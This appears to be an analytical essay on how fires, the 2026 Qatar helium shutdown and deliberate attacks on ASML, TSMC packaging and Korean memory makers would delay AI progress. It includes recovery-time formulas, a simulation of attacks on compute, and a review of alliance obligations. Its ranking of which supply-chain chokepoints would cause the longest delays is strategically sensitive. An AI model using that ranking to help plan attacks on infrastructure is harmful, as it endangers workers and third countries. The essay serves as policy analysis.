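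Other customers turned to Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 28.5% to 23.8% in the last quarter of 2013 (Wu, 2014, *DRAM Industry Value Grows for Fifth Consecutive Quarter in 4Q13*). Samsung gained the most because it had already begun volume production on a newer process and so had the most stock. SK Hynix lowered some contract prices to keep its customers.

The fire did little visible harm to shipments of final products. The research firm IDC (2014) counted 82.2 million PCs shipped in the last quarter of 2013, down 5.6% from a year earlier, which was slightly better than the 6% fall it had forecast before the quarter ended. TrendForce found no significant effect on mobile DRAM, whose shipments grew 3% from the previous quarter.

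Memory makers had more room to adjust in 2013 than they do now, because PC sales fell by 10% that year and SK Hynix could shift capacity from flash. In 2026, memory is already so scarce that IDC expects PC shipments to fall by 11.3%. A loss as large as Wuxi would probably do more damage today, and HBM buyers would have fewer other suppliers.

The fire also left much of the site intact. If SK Hynix had to rebuild a fab from the ground up at the pace of M15X, it would lose 27 to 28 months of that fab's output, about 11 times what Wuxi lost. The Wuxi recovery is therefore useful evidence of how a company can recover from damage to a plant, but an estimate based on it would badly understate the effect of losing a whole plant.

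### Price jumps and missing output

Prices jumped quickly in all three peacetime cases, but the size of the jump was a poor guide to how much output was lost.

| Event | Output lost before others replaced any of it | Price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Resin, 1993 | Three months of world resin supply | 128% for memory on the spot market |
| Hard drives, 2011 | About six weeks of world drive supply | About 50% per gigabyte for Backblaze |
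| DRAM, 2013 | About 11 days of world DRAM supply | 44.5% on the spot market, 20% under contract |

The 1993 loss of resin was large, but most chipmakers still had enough to keep working. Memory prices more than doubled anyway because buyers feared a shortage and rushed to stock up. After the Wuxi fire, spot prices rose by 44.5% in less than two weeks, according to TrendForce, before the wafers lost in the fire could have become finished chips. The rise ended within months as Samsung and SK Hynix increased production, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Industry Analysis and Outlook-4Q13* (2013).

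Higher prices also move money from buyers to suppliers. DRAM revenue rose by 5% in the quarter after the Wuxi fire, even though the industry shipped less memory than it otherwise would have. SK Hynix's operating profit fell by a third in that quarter, but *SK Hynix Q4 net profit hit by plant fire* (2014) reports that 2013 as a whole was a record year for the company.

A high price slows an AI developer if it forces the company to buy fewer accelerators. A rich developer may pay more and get nearly as many as before, while poorer ones go without. Together, developers still can't buy more accelerators than suppliers can make, so lost output is a better measure of delay than price.

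These cases support Branwen's view that trouble at a few plants can affect buyers worldwide. They give much less support to the idea that such trouble slows the underlying technology. Memory makers continued to improve their processes after the Wuxi fire, and Micron still planned to start volume production on a 20-nanometer process by the end of 2014. If a plant closes for six months while research continues, customers get fewer chips during those months, but the next generation can still arrive on time. The delay is longer if engineers also develop the next generation at the closed plant, or if the plant's revenue was paying for that work.

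Branwen expects that if the attacks were confined to one country and its neighbors, the industry would rebuild elsewhere, with a delay of years rather than decades. That would be a long wait for a company that needs chips for its next model, but it would not end Moore's law.

His point about concentration has become stronger since the events in the essay. Sumitomo had competitors with idle capacity, and SK Hynix's customers could buy from Samsung or Micron. No other company makes EUV scanners, and TSMC's rivals in packaging can do only a fraction of its work. The mild outcomes of 1993 and 2013 therefore aren't a reliable forecast of the effects of losing ASML's scanners or TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and neither are the outcomes of the Berlin fire and the 2024 earthquake.

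### When the attacks continue

Accidents happen once, and the owner can usually start repairs as soon as the site is safe. At Schweinfurt, German managers had four months without another raid, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey credits them with making good use of the time. By contrast, the Allies began bombing Germany's synthetic oil plants in May 1944 and returned after each repair.

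Production at these plants fell from 310,000 tons a month before the attacks to 17,000 in September. Several thousand workers restored part of the output at Leuna, the largest plant, about ten days after the first raid, but the Allies soon bombed the plant again. They attacked it 22 times, and it averaged 9% of its capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. The Allies dropped more than 18,000 tons of bombs on Leuna alone, compared with about 12,000 on the bearing plants.

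Germany had broken up and moved its bearing industry, but its oil plants were too large and complicated for that. Its fuel stocks were practically gone in six months. By December fuel was so short that German armored units ran out during their last big offensive in the west.

The damage also spread to other industries, because the same plants supplied much of Germany's nitrogen, which is used in both explosives and fertilizer. The government protected the supply for explosives by taking nitrogen from farmers, but by the end of 1944 little was left to take, and explosives production fell. AI buyers could similarly get through a shortage of advanced logic for a while by taking supply from other users, but not a shortage of HBM or CoWoS.

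A fab has more in common with Leuna than with a bearing factory. Its owner can't divide production among small workshops, and would need years instead of days to restore a destroyed plant. A single loss could therefore last much longer than any in the oil campaign. But to prevent any recovery, an attacker would also have to attack the replacement fabs, which companies would probably build in other countries. The Allies could keep attacking because they were already in an all-out war with Germany. A state that only wanted to slow a rival's AI program would have to start a war with the supplier's country, and perhaps with several others.

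## The 2026 attack on Qatar's helium supply

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian attacks shut down Ras Laffan, a gas complex in Qatar that made about a third of the world's helium. Chip plants in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan relied on that helium, although none of those countries was fighting. Iran does not seem to have considered chips when it chose the target, but the shutdown is the closest recent parallel to an attack on a chip supplier because it came from a war and lasted for months.

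### The dates and the amount lost

Reports of the first attack differ by a few days. The United States and Israel began the war on February 28. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reports that drone attacks led Qatar's state gas company to halt production on March 2. On March 4 the company declared force majeure, which excuses a supplier from its contracts when events beyond its control prevent delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* gives the same dates. A later Tom's Hardware article, *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, puts the attack on February 28 and the declaration on March 2. Its attack date is probably a confusion with the first day of the war.

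Iran struck the complex again on March 18 and 19. These strikes did the lasting damage, hitting two of the 14 trains, the units that chill natural gas into a liquid (LNG). QatarEnergy, the state company, expects repairs to take three to five years, according to The National's *Qatar LNG won't return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say* (2026). An explosion at another gas plant in the complex killed 13 people in June, but the company treated it as an accident and said it would not affect exports, according to Rigzone's *Qatar Says Ras Laffan Blast Will Not Affect LNG Exports*.

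Estimates of the lost helium range from 27 to 33% of world supply. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic meters in 2025, or 33%, while TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026) cites an estimate of 27 to 30%. These figures are for a complete stop in Qatari supply. The physical damage accounts for much less, since the company said the damage would reduce Qatar's annual helium exports by 14%, which is less than 5% of world supply. Most of the loss came from the shutdown of undamaged trains and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf.

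### Why fabs need helium

Etching a pattern into a silicon wafer heats it. The fab blows helium across the back of the wafer to carry the heat away evenly, because uneven temperatures would spoil the pattern. Helium conducts heat very well and doesn't react with anything in the machine. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better but burns. Neon doesn't react either, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said it might cost 10,000 times as much.

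Fabs also use helium to cool EUV scanners and to carry reactive chemicals when they deposit thin films. Helium atoms are small enough to pass through holes that stop other gases, so engineers use the gas to find leaks in vacuum chambers. At Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, 40 to 50% of the machines need helium. The company's president told CBS News, in *Helium is way more important than you might think*, that hundreds of steps involve it. According to Forbes, as relayed by TrendForce, memory fabs and CoWoS lines are especially sensitive to a shortage, so a severe one could have delayed AI accelerators at both the memory and packaging stages.

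Producers can't easily make more helium when the price rises, because most of it is a by-product of natural gas. Qatar separates it out while chilling the gas, so its helium production stops if its gas liquefaction units shut down.

Helium is also hard to ship. It stays liquid only below about −269°C, and even a well-insulated container slowly warms up, so after 35 to 48 days the liquid turns to gas and escapes through pressure valves. The war stranded about 200 of these containers in the Middle East. They cost around $1 million each and there are few spares, so even producers with helium to sell had trouble moving it.

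This limit applies to liquid in transit, and helium in sealed storage can last much longer. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* cites a consultant's estimate that stored helium leaks at 0.1 to 1% a month, depending on the seals. At the higher rate, a stock would shrink by about 6% in half a year. That may be why one industry consultant thought chipmakers could store only about six weeks' supply while Korean companies reported several months. Large gas suppliers also keep helium in underground salt caverns, two in the United States and one in Germany.

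### Stocks in Korea, Taiwan and Japan

South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan's exposure is harder to establish. TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) cites a Taiwanese report that only about 30% of the island's helium came from Qatar, with the rest from the United States, other countries and domestic sources. But *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwanese chipmakers' rare-gas imports at nearly 88%, up from 46% four years earlier. Rare gases also include neon and others, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is too large to accept the lower one without further evidence.

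| Place | Share from Qatar in 2025 | Stock reported in March and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 64.7% of helium imports | About six months at Samsung and SK Hynix; four months in a government count |
| Taiwan | About 30% of helium, or nearly 88% of rare-gas imports | More than two months at TSMC |
| Japan | About 37% of helium imports | Enough to last until early May |

A stock lasts longer when only part of the supply stops:

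time until the stock runs out = stock in months of normal use / share of supply lost

If Samsung and SK Hynix had six months of helium in stock and lost 64.7% of their supply, they could run normally for about nine months without finding a replacement. With four months in stock, they could run for about six. A two-month stock would last TSMC nearly seven months if Qatar had supplied 30% of its helium, but only a little over two months if Qatar had supplied 88%. These estimates assume that each company got the same share of its helium from Qatar as its country did.

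Recycling stretches the stock further. Samsung began capturing and purifying used helium on some lines in April 2025, and projected that doing so on all lines would cut its helium use by 18.6%. With that saving, a six-month stock would last about 13 months instead of nine. TrendForce also relays a claim that TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of its helium at leading fabs. If that applies to all the helium those fabs use, they could run on a small fraction of their usual deliveries. But an official in the Korean industry told The Star (*Middle East tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks*) that recycling could cover only about 20% of demand. TSMC's figure may therefore describe only the helium that enters its recovery system.

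### How chipmakers found other supplies

By early April, Samsung and SK Hynix had signed more long-term contracts, at higher prices, with Linde and Air Products, two industrial gas companies that get most of their helium from the United States. By July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

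American helium exports rose by 70% after the war began, and some suppliers drew on their cavern stocks. Fabs could not always switch quickly, because they need very pure gas and can take months to qualify a new source. Rich Brooke, a former executive of the gas supplier Air Liquide, says in CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* that chipmakers had traditionally qualified only two sources, Qatar and Exxon. Of the two, only Exxon was outside the war zone.

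Chipmakers also had priority. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, told Chan that suppliers serve chipmaking and medicine first when helium is scarce. Chipmakers use an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's helium, so even with a third of production gone, the world was still making more than three times as much as they used. They could also afford to outbid other buyers, because helium accounts for less than 1% of the cost of making a wafer. Tripling the price of helium would raise that cost by less than 2%.

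Other users bore more of the loss. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium it had used the year before, and the laboratory's staff had to consider which research magnets to give up. Priority did not fully protect every chipmaker, since one of Polar's three suppliers rationed its deliveries.

Governments made the shortage worse by restricting exports. China temporarily banned helium exports, and Russia limited its own to meet military needs (Krugel 2026, *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*). Asian chipmakers now depend on the United States for much of the helium they used to get from Qatar, and most US helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming. A second large loss of supply would be harder to replace.

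### What people expected in March

The most alarming forecasts were about how soon the shortage would reach the fabs. On March 4 Kornbluth warned that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move equipment and approve new suppliers, which could take months. The "two-week clock" in the Tom's Hardware headline refers to this rearrangement of the supply chain, not to when fabs would run out. Later that month, Kornbluth expected the shortage to arrive within a few weeks. Tom's Hardware also expected it to affect fabs within weeks.

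Chipmakers were much calmer. TSMC expected no significant impact, and SK Hynix saw "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it. Both had reason to reassure customers, but so far they appear to have been right. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) found at the end of July that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad production disruptions. In November, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plants closing, although she doesn't work in the chip industry.

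The companies' announcements support this. Memory revenue grew strongly in the third quarter, although part of the growth came from higher DRAM prices. SK Hynix's decision in October to bring forward full production at its new M15X fab is stronger evidence, because the company would have had little reason to do so if it couldn't get enough helium for its existing fabs. TSMC blamed its shortages on packaging capacity and test machines. A loss of 1 or 2% of output could still have gone unnoticed among these larger changes.

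It is less clear how much new suppliers helped. If the Korean companies really had six months of stock, it could have lasted through November without replacement supplies. With only four months, they would have run short by about October. TSMC probably needed new supplies much sooner, if the 88% figure is roughly right.

Price forecasts were more accurate. Spot prices had doubled by March 21, and analysts quoted in The Star expected a further rise of 25 to 50% if the disruption lasted two or three months. By October prices had tripled, reaching the top of that range but later than forecast. Others had warned of $2,000 per thousand cubic feet, four times the price before the war. Spot sales normally make up about 2% of the market, so these prices are weak evidence of what chipmakers paid under contract.

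Kornbluth thought the first months, while suppliers repositioned their containers, would probably be the worst. The rise in prices suggests the shortage did not ease much for buyers without contracts. In late October he was still calling it a global shortage and said it would probably end if the strait reopened, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026).

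### Qatar's slow return

QatarEnergy began preparing to resume production as soon as the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April. It restarted two small LNG trains, according to a source cited in Baird Maritime's *QatarEnergy moves to bring LNG production back online*, but it still couldn't ship much gas through the Strait of Hormuz. In June the company told buyers that it could restore half its LNG capacity within a month of safe passage and about 80% within two, according to Business Standard's *Qatar plans to rapidly boost LNG production after Strait of Hormuz opens*. Qatar's prime minister predicted normal production within a few weeks. On July 8 the United States resumed large-scale strikes on Iran.

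Exports picked up in the autumn. Qatar was on course to ship 3.3 million tonnes of LNG in November, the most since the war began (Rahman, 2026, *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began*). That is about half of the complex's monthly capacity. TASS's *Qatar's LNG exports hit highest level since start of US-Iran conflict* cites satellite evidence that nine of the 14 trains were active. But the company had extended force majeure for some customers into early December.

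LNG shipments don't show how much helium Qatar is exporting, because helium needs separate equipment and containers. It isn't publicly known how badly the attacks damaged the helium equipment. A new LNG train should begin production in the first quarter of 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026). If the damaged trains take three to five years to repair, they will restart between 2029 and 2031.

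### Why scanners and memory would be harder to replace

The helium case shows that chipmakers can get through the loss of a third of the supply of a vital material if they have stocks, other suppliers and priority over other buyers. The 1993 resin shortage had mild effects for similar reasons. Losing an EUV scanner factory or a Korean memory fab would leave customers with far fewer alternatives.

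Helium from Wyoming works as well as helium from Qatar once a supplier has purified it and a fab has approved it. HBM is harder to replace because it has to work with a particular accelerator and only three companies make it in volume. If all the Korean plants closed, the world would lose about 80% of its HBM supply. AI buyers already take about 90% of all HBM, so even if they bought everything that was left, they would have at most 22% of their former supply. In the helium shortage, chipmakers could in principle keep their full supply by outbidding other buyers.

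Ras Laffan also survived largely intact. Twelve of its 14 trains escaped serious damage, and QatarEnergy kept the plant ready to raise output quickly if ships could pass. The owner of a destroyed DRAM fab would wait about two years for its first new wafers, even with open shipping routes.

Fabs consume helium every day but can keep using the scanners they own, so chipmakers would have more time to respond to the loss of ASML's factory than to a helium shortage. However, they couldn't buy EUV scanners elsewhere, because only ASML makes them.

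## Comparing the delays: a worked calculation and a simulation

One calculation can combine construction schedules, stock levels and market shares to estimate how much accelerator supply customers would lose. The answers are rough because several inputs are guesses, but they show which inputs matter most.

### The inputs side by side

In the table below, "measured" means that a company has done what the entry describes or reported the figure. "Estimated" figures come from company plans, analysts or simple arithmetic based on those sources, and "assumed" marks a judgment without direct evidence. Korean memory has two columns because losing the lines that stack HBM would have different effects from losing the fabs that make its DRAM.

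| | EUV scanner factory | CoWoS lines | HBM stacking lines | DRAM fabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to restart | 24 months or more (assumed) | 9–12 months in surviving buildings (estimated); up to 26 for a new plant (measured) | 12 months in a surviving clean room (estimated); 30–36 for a new plant (estimated) | 22–25 months for one small fab (measured); up to 36 for larger ones (estimated) |
| Time to ramp | 12 months or more (assumed) | 12 months (assumed) to 22 (estimated) | 12 months (assumed) to 24 (estimated) | 7–10 months for one fab (estimated); 36 for many at once (assumed) |
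| Buffer | Installed scanners keep working (measured); stock of spare parts unknown | 1–2 months (estimated) | 1–4 months (assumed) | 1–4 months (assumed) |
| Substitutes | No other maker (measured) | Replace 10–20% of lost supply (assumed) | Micron, with about 20% of HBM revenue (measured) | Micron, plus converted DRAM lines (estimated) |
| AI share | About 12% of advanced logic (estimated); no figure for scanners | 80% to over 90% (estimated) | Over 90% (estimated) | HBM is about a tenth of Samsung's DRAM bits (estimated) |
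| Accelerator deliveries first fall after | Up to 15 months or more (estimated) | About 2 months (estimated) | 3–4 months (estimated) | 4–7 months (assumed) |

The evidence is best on how quickly a company can build one more plant and worst on ASML, because nobody has ever had to rebuild ASML's main factory. The 24 months in the table is roughly the time SK Hynix allows for a new clean-room building, with no time added for ASML's special equipment.

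The AI shares cover fewer chips than they appear to, because the data described in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* leave out Chinese accelerators and anything made on a process newer than 3 nanometers.

The last row includes the time parts spend in later stages of production. After a restart, the first new parts would take just as long to get through those stages. Work in progress therefore postpones a shortage without shortening it, and only spare stock reduces the total loss.

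### Calculating the lost output

The loss, in months of normal output, is

L = max(0, f × (s + r/2) − b).

Here f is the share of supply lost after substitution, and s, r and b are the months of restart, ramp and buffer. The ramp counts for half its length because the formula assumes a steady recovery.

Suppose TSMC lost all its CoWoS machines but kept the buildings and staff. It might wait nine months for new machines and spend three more testing the lines, so s is 12. Assume that it then regained full capacity in another 12 months, which is nearly twice as fast as it has been adding lines, and that other packagers replaced a tenth of the lost supply. With one month of stock,

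L = 0.9 × (12 + 12/2) − 1 = 15.2.

Customers would be short by 15.2 months of normal output, spread over about two years. Each extra month before the restart would add 0.9 months to the shortfall, and each extra month of ramp-up would add 0.45. If substitutes replaced 20% of the lost output instead of 10%, the shortfall would drop by 1.8 months. An extra month of stock would cut the shortfall by one month.

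The next table gives a low and a high case for each industry. Every case assumes that a whole national industry stops, rather than a single plant.

| Supply that stops | Case | f | s | r | b | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging in Taiwan | Low | 0.8 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 10.0 |
| | High | 0.9 | 26 | 22 | 1 | 32.3 |
| HBM stacking in Korea | Low | 0.7 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 8.6 |
| | High | 0.8 | 36 | 24 | 1 | 37.4 |
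| DRAM fabs in Korea | Low | 0.55 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 10.0 |
| | High | 0.8 | 36 | 36 | 1 | 42.2 |

In the low cases for packaging and stacking, the buildings survive and only the machines need replacing. In the high cases, the companies start from bare ground and then add capacity at about the pace of their recent expansion. The larger buffers for memory combine up to two months of HBM with up to two months of finished accelerators.

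The low case for DRAM assumes that Korea loses only the fabs that make dies for HBM, and that its other DRAM lines survive and can switch to making them. If conversion yields nothing for six months and then restores 4% of the lost capacity each month, about the pace of Samsung's expansion plan, converted lines would be replacing 64% of the loss by the time the first rebuilt fab opened in month 22. Averaged over the whole outage, customers would lose about two-thirds of what they would have lost without conversion. Since Korea makes about 80% of HBM, f is roughly 0.55. In the high case, all the Korean DRAM fabs stop, so there is little left to convert.

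The low cases are all close to ten months, and the high cases run from 32 to 42 months. The choice of industry therefore matters less than the extent of the damage, especially whether the buildings survive. Hendrycks and Khoja's phrase "for months or years" is accurate for each of these industries, but it covers a fourfold range of delays.

The formula gives a sensible answer for the 2013 Wuxi memory fire, which removed about 0.4 months of world DRAM supply. One month of stock would have covered that loss, so L is zero, and PC shipments did hold up.

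It also understates the loss in a growing industry, because it measures "normal" output at the level before the stoppage. At the 80% annual growth that TSMC expects for CoWoS, customers would lose about 16 months of output at that level during a 12-month stoppage.

The results for different suppliers shouldn't be added together. If packaging and HBM stacking both stopped, TSMC and the memory makers could rebuild at the same time, and accelerator supply would recover at the pace of the slower one.

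### Why EUV scanners need a separate calculation

A closure at ASML stops chipmakers only from adding scanners, so how much it delays AI depends on whether AI buyers can get wafers from someone else.

If AI designers started with 12% of advanced logic wafers and doubled their use each year while total output stayed the same, they would take 24% after one year, 48% after two and 96% after three. Accelerator production could in principle keep doubling for three years without any new scanners, although makers of phones and PCs would have almost nothing left by the end. Governments and other customers would probably resist well before that. AI's share has also been rising since 2025, which shortens the period.

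Memory might become a limit sooner, because HBM has hardly any other buyers to outbid and the newest DRAM needs EUV scanners too.

The delay would be much longer if the fabs also lost scanners they already had. An illustrative loss of 130 scanners would be about 40% more than ASML's combined EUV sales in 2024 and 2025. At its 2026 capacity of 65 low-NA machines a year, ASML would need two years to replace them, even if every new machine went to the damaged fabs. At the 85 a year planned for 2027, it would need about 18 months, and at the 110 a year under study for 2028, about 14 months.

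Installing the first replacement and getting it working could add as much as nine months. With a nine-month restart and a 24-month ramp, those fabs would lose 21 months of the output that had depended on the missing scanners. If ASML's factory had also closed, no replacements could arrive until it reopened. If that took 24 months, the loss would rise to 45 months. This is the only combination in which the delays add together.

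### How the ranking depends on the question

In the high cases, the Korean DRAM fabs would take longest to repair, with 42 months of lost output, followed by stacking and packaging. This order is not very certain, because the gap between DRAM and stacking comes entirely from an assumed ramp of 36 months instead of 24. ASML's factory might take longer than any of them to rebuild, but chipmakers could keep producing in the meantime.

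Stopping packaging would cause the earliest shortage, after about two months. Stopping HBM stacking would take a month or two longer to affect deliveries, because TSMC could first use up its stock of HBM. Closing the scanner factory alone would take the longest.

The damage would be most confined to AI if only the HBM stacking lines stopped. Advanced packaging is a little less specific to AI because some server CPUs also use it. Losing DRAM fabs would do much more damage outside AI. Samsung's fabs make about nine bits of ordinary DRAM for every bit of HBM, so closing them all would take far more memory from other customers than from AI.

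Stacking and packaging are therefore the closest to what people usually call an AI chokepoint, but in the good cases both could recover after losing less than a year of output. The losses that would be hardest to recover from would also do the most harm outside AI.

### Why market concentration does not settle it

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these markets by concentration, using a measure from antitrust policy called the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index:

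HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is supplier i's market share, as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. HBM scores 4,174, CoWoS packaging 8,100 and EUV scanners about 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, which is about 2.4 for HBM, 1.2 for packaging and one for scanners.

By contrast, cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of leading AI models about 1,150. Akimitsu concludes that regulators pay most attention to the least concentrated part of the industry, while the most concentrated parts are in foreign countries that American antitrust law can't reach. That is a fair point about policy, but the index doesn't account for time, stock or other uses of a product. By concentration, scanners rank first, packaging second and HBM third. Ranking the suppliers by how closely the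 damage would be confined to AI reverses that order, provided that only the stacking of HBM stops.

The index is a poor guide to recovery, as gallium shows. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, so gallium scores 9,804, nearly as high as EUV scanners. But gallium is a by-product of making alumina from bauxite. Western refiners already process about a third of the world's alumina and could add equipment to extract the gallium in it, whereas no comparable plants could be adapted to make EUV scanners. Akimitsu cites one assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times as much gallium as is currently produced.

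The index can also change while the danger stays the same. When SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% to 50% between the first and second quarters of 2026, the score fell from about 4,250 to 3,900, but a DRAM fab still takes just as long to build. Samsung and SK Hynix could both lose their plants in a war in Korea, so it makes more sense to assess that risk by country than by company. Treating the two as one supplier with 82% of the market raises the score to about 7,000.

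Concentration does help to estimate f, the share of supply that others can't replace, but the ease of substitution matters as much as the number of suppliers. Akimitsu cites the economists Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers harmed customers most when the input was specific and hard to replace.

Akimitsu also distinguishes losing an input from paying more for it. When an input's price rises slightly, the product's cost rises by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would hardly matter, so the danger is running out of it.

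That reasoning also holds fairly well for packaging, but not for HBM. At the cost shares Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025, doubling packaging prices would raise the component costs of the same accelerators by 15%, while doubling HBM prices would raise them by 63%. An HBM shortage could therefore slow some AI developers by raising prices, even before anyone ran out of memory.

### A simulation of attacks on computing power

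An attacker's aim is to delay AI itself, so lost accelerators are only part of what it would care about. A simulation published online in 2026 estimates that delay. It starts with the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of AI, such as superintelligence or AI that outperforms human AI researchers. It then compares when the United States or China would reach that level with and without an attack.

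The simulation takes its growth in computing power from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which was written for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. *Compute Forecast* measures the world's AI computing power in equivalent Nvidia H100s and projects it from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. The simulation uses data from Epoch AI to divide this total among countries and data centers. China's share falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack, because the simulation assumes that imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips become harder.

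The remaining input is a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer chips. Researchers find these algorithms partly by running experiments on chips, so losing chips also slows algorithmic progress.

In the simulation, destroying 50 to 90% of a country's existing chips causes little delay because so many new ones arrive afterward. Attacks on the supply chain produce a peak delay nearly ten times as long.

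As a simplified example, suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year. If it loses 90% of them today and deliveries continue as planned, in three years it will have 7.1 times today's stock instead of eight times, which puts it about two months behind schedule. If it instead keeps all its chips but receives no new ones for a year, and growth then resumes at the old pace, it will have only four times today's stock after three years. It will be a year behind schedule and will stay that far behind.

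The comparison somewhat understates the delay from attacks on data centers, because new chips need buildings and power as well. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts a typical large GPU purchase at roughly half a year and data-center construction at one to two years. xAI built its Colossus center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but that was exceptionally fast. A country that lost most of its data centers might have nowhere to put new chips when they arrived. The simulation also assumes that the country spends whatever it takes to stay on its original schedule, although private investors might hesitate to pay for new data centers after an attack.

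Attacks on suppliers become less useful as the target country accumulates chips. By the time the attacker has clear evidence that powerful AI is near, the target may already have installed most of the computing power needed for it. An earlier attack would cause a longer delay, but the attacker would have much weaker grounds for such a drastic step.

Software progress reduces the delay an attacker can cause. If algorithms in the example above also become twice as efficient each year, the useful computing power of the whole stock grows fourfold, and a project that needs 16 times today's level would be ready in two years. If chip deliveries stopped for the first year while the algorithms kept improving, it would be ready in two and a half years, a delay of only six months. The delay would be longer in the simulation, where software progress slows when researchers have fewer chips.

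Combining both kinds of attack makes the delay last longer without raising its peak much, since a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones. The most extreme scenario removes 90% of existing chips and then 90% of each month's additions, which would require continuing attacks on the rival's territory. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than about three years. Across all the scenarios, the author roughly estimates a delay of one to five years.

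The simulation does not test scanners, packaging and memory separately, so its results can't show which matters most. Its supply-chain attack stops advanced chip fabs and CoWoS packaging together, with the damage limited to TSMC and China's SMIC, and removes more than 90% of future computing power for years. ASML and the HBM makers keep working in the simulation, so the results can't be used to estimate the effect of closing ASML's factory. An attack on packaging alone would probably cause a shorter delay than the simulated attack, because the fabs would keep running and TSMC could store processor dies.

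The country under attack could also pool its remaining chips. In the simulation, the government can give the leading AI company 90% of them, along with 90% of any later deliveries. The company then uses them all for research, whereas before the attack it used 37% of its computing power to serve customers.

Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's chips and spends 63% of their computing power on research, or about 16% of the national total. If an attack destroyed half of all chips and the government pooled the rest, the company would have 45% of the original total for research, almost three times as much as before. If the attack destroyed 90%, it would have 9%, a little over half its earlier amount.

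In the simulation, pooling nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and suppliers. An attack on suppliers alone leaves every installed chip in place, and pooling can then give the leading company more computing power than it would have had without the attack, which would speed up its project.

The simulation probably makes pooling look too easy, because the pooling happens in the same month as the attack. A government would need time to take over the chips and settle disputes with their owners. The chips would also be spread over many data centers, which makes them harder to use for a single large training run than for many separate experiments. Other companies and their customers would lose access to them. But a government that believed its rival was willing to go to war over AI might accept these problems.

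## The third countries: the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea

The simulation counts the chips a country would lose, but an attack on a supplier would also be an attack on the country where it operates. For ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers, that would usually be a third country, neither the attacker nor the rival. That country and its allies could respond in ways that harm the attacker more than delaying the rival's AI program would help it.

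### Who the third countries would be

The Netherlands and South Korea would be third countries whether China attacked these suppliers to slow the American program or the United States attacked them to slow the Chinese program. Both are American allies, so in the second case the attacker would be their own ally.

Taiwan is harder to classify. It has its own government, armed forces, currency and borders, and the People's Republic of China has never governed it, but Beijing claims the island as part of China. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) cites China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005, under which China would use force if Taiwan broke away or if peaceful unification became impossible. The United States recognizes Beijing as the only legitimate government of China and acknowledges its claim to Taiwan without accepting it.

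| | If China acts against the American program | If the United States acts against the Chinese program |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Third country, allied with the target | Third country, allied with the attacker |
| South Korea | Third country, allied with the target | Third country, allied with the attacker |
| Taiwan | Third country in practice; Beijing would call the attack an internal matter | Third country in practice; Beijing could call it an attack on China |

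The two cases are not equally likely. American developers depend on these suppliers far more than Chinese developers do, so China has more to gain from such an attack, although it would also lose chips and equipment that it still buys.

### What the alliances require

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, NATO members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then help the victim with "such action as it deems necessary." That can include armed force but doesn't have to, so an ally could arguably meet the obligation with supplies or sanctions. NATO has invoked the article only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

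The Netherlands also belongs to the European Union. If one member suffers armed aggression, the others owe it aid "by all the means in their power." That wording is stronger than NATO's, although the EU has no comparable joint military command. The EU obligation would matter most if the attacker were the United States, which has no vote in the EU. The North Atlantic Treaty forbids members to use force against one another, but NATO decides by consensus, so Washington could block a joint response.

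The US–South Korea treaty of 1953 covers armed attacks in the Pacific on territory that either country administers. Each country declares that it would "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its constitutional processes. Like NATO's treaty, it does not specify what that action must be. But the United States keeps tens of thousands of troops in South Korea, and an attack that killed some of them would make it very hard for Washington to stay out. The treaty would also oblige South Korea to respond in some form if China struck American territory in the Pacific, and South Korea might then become a party to the war.

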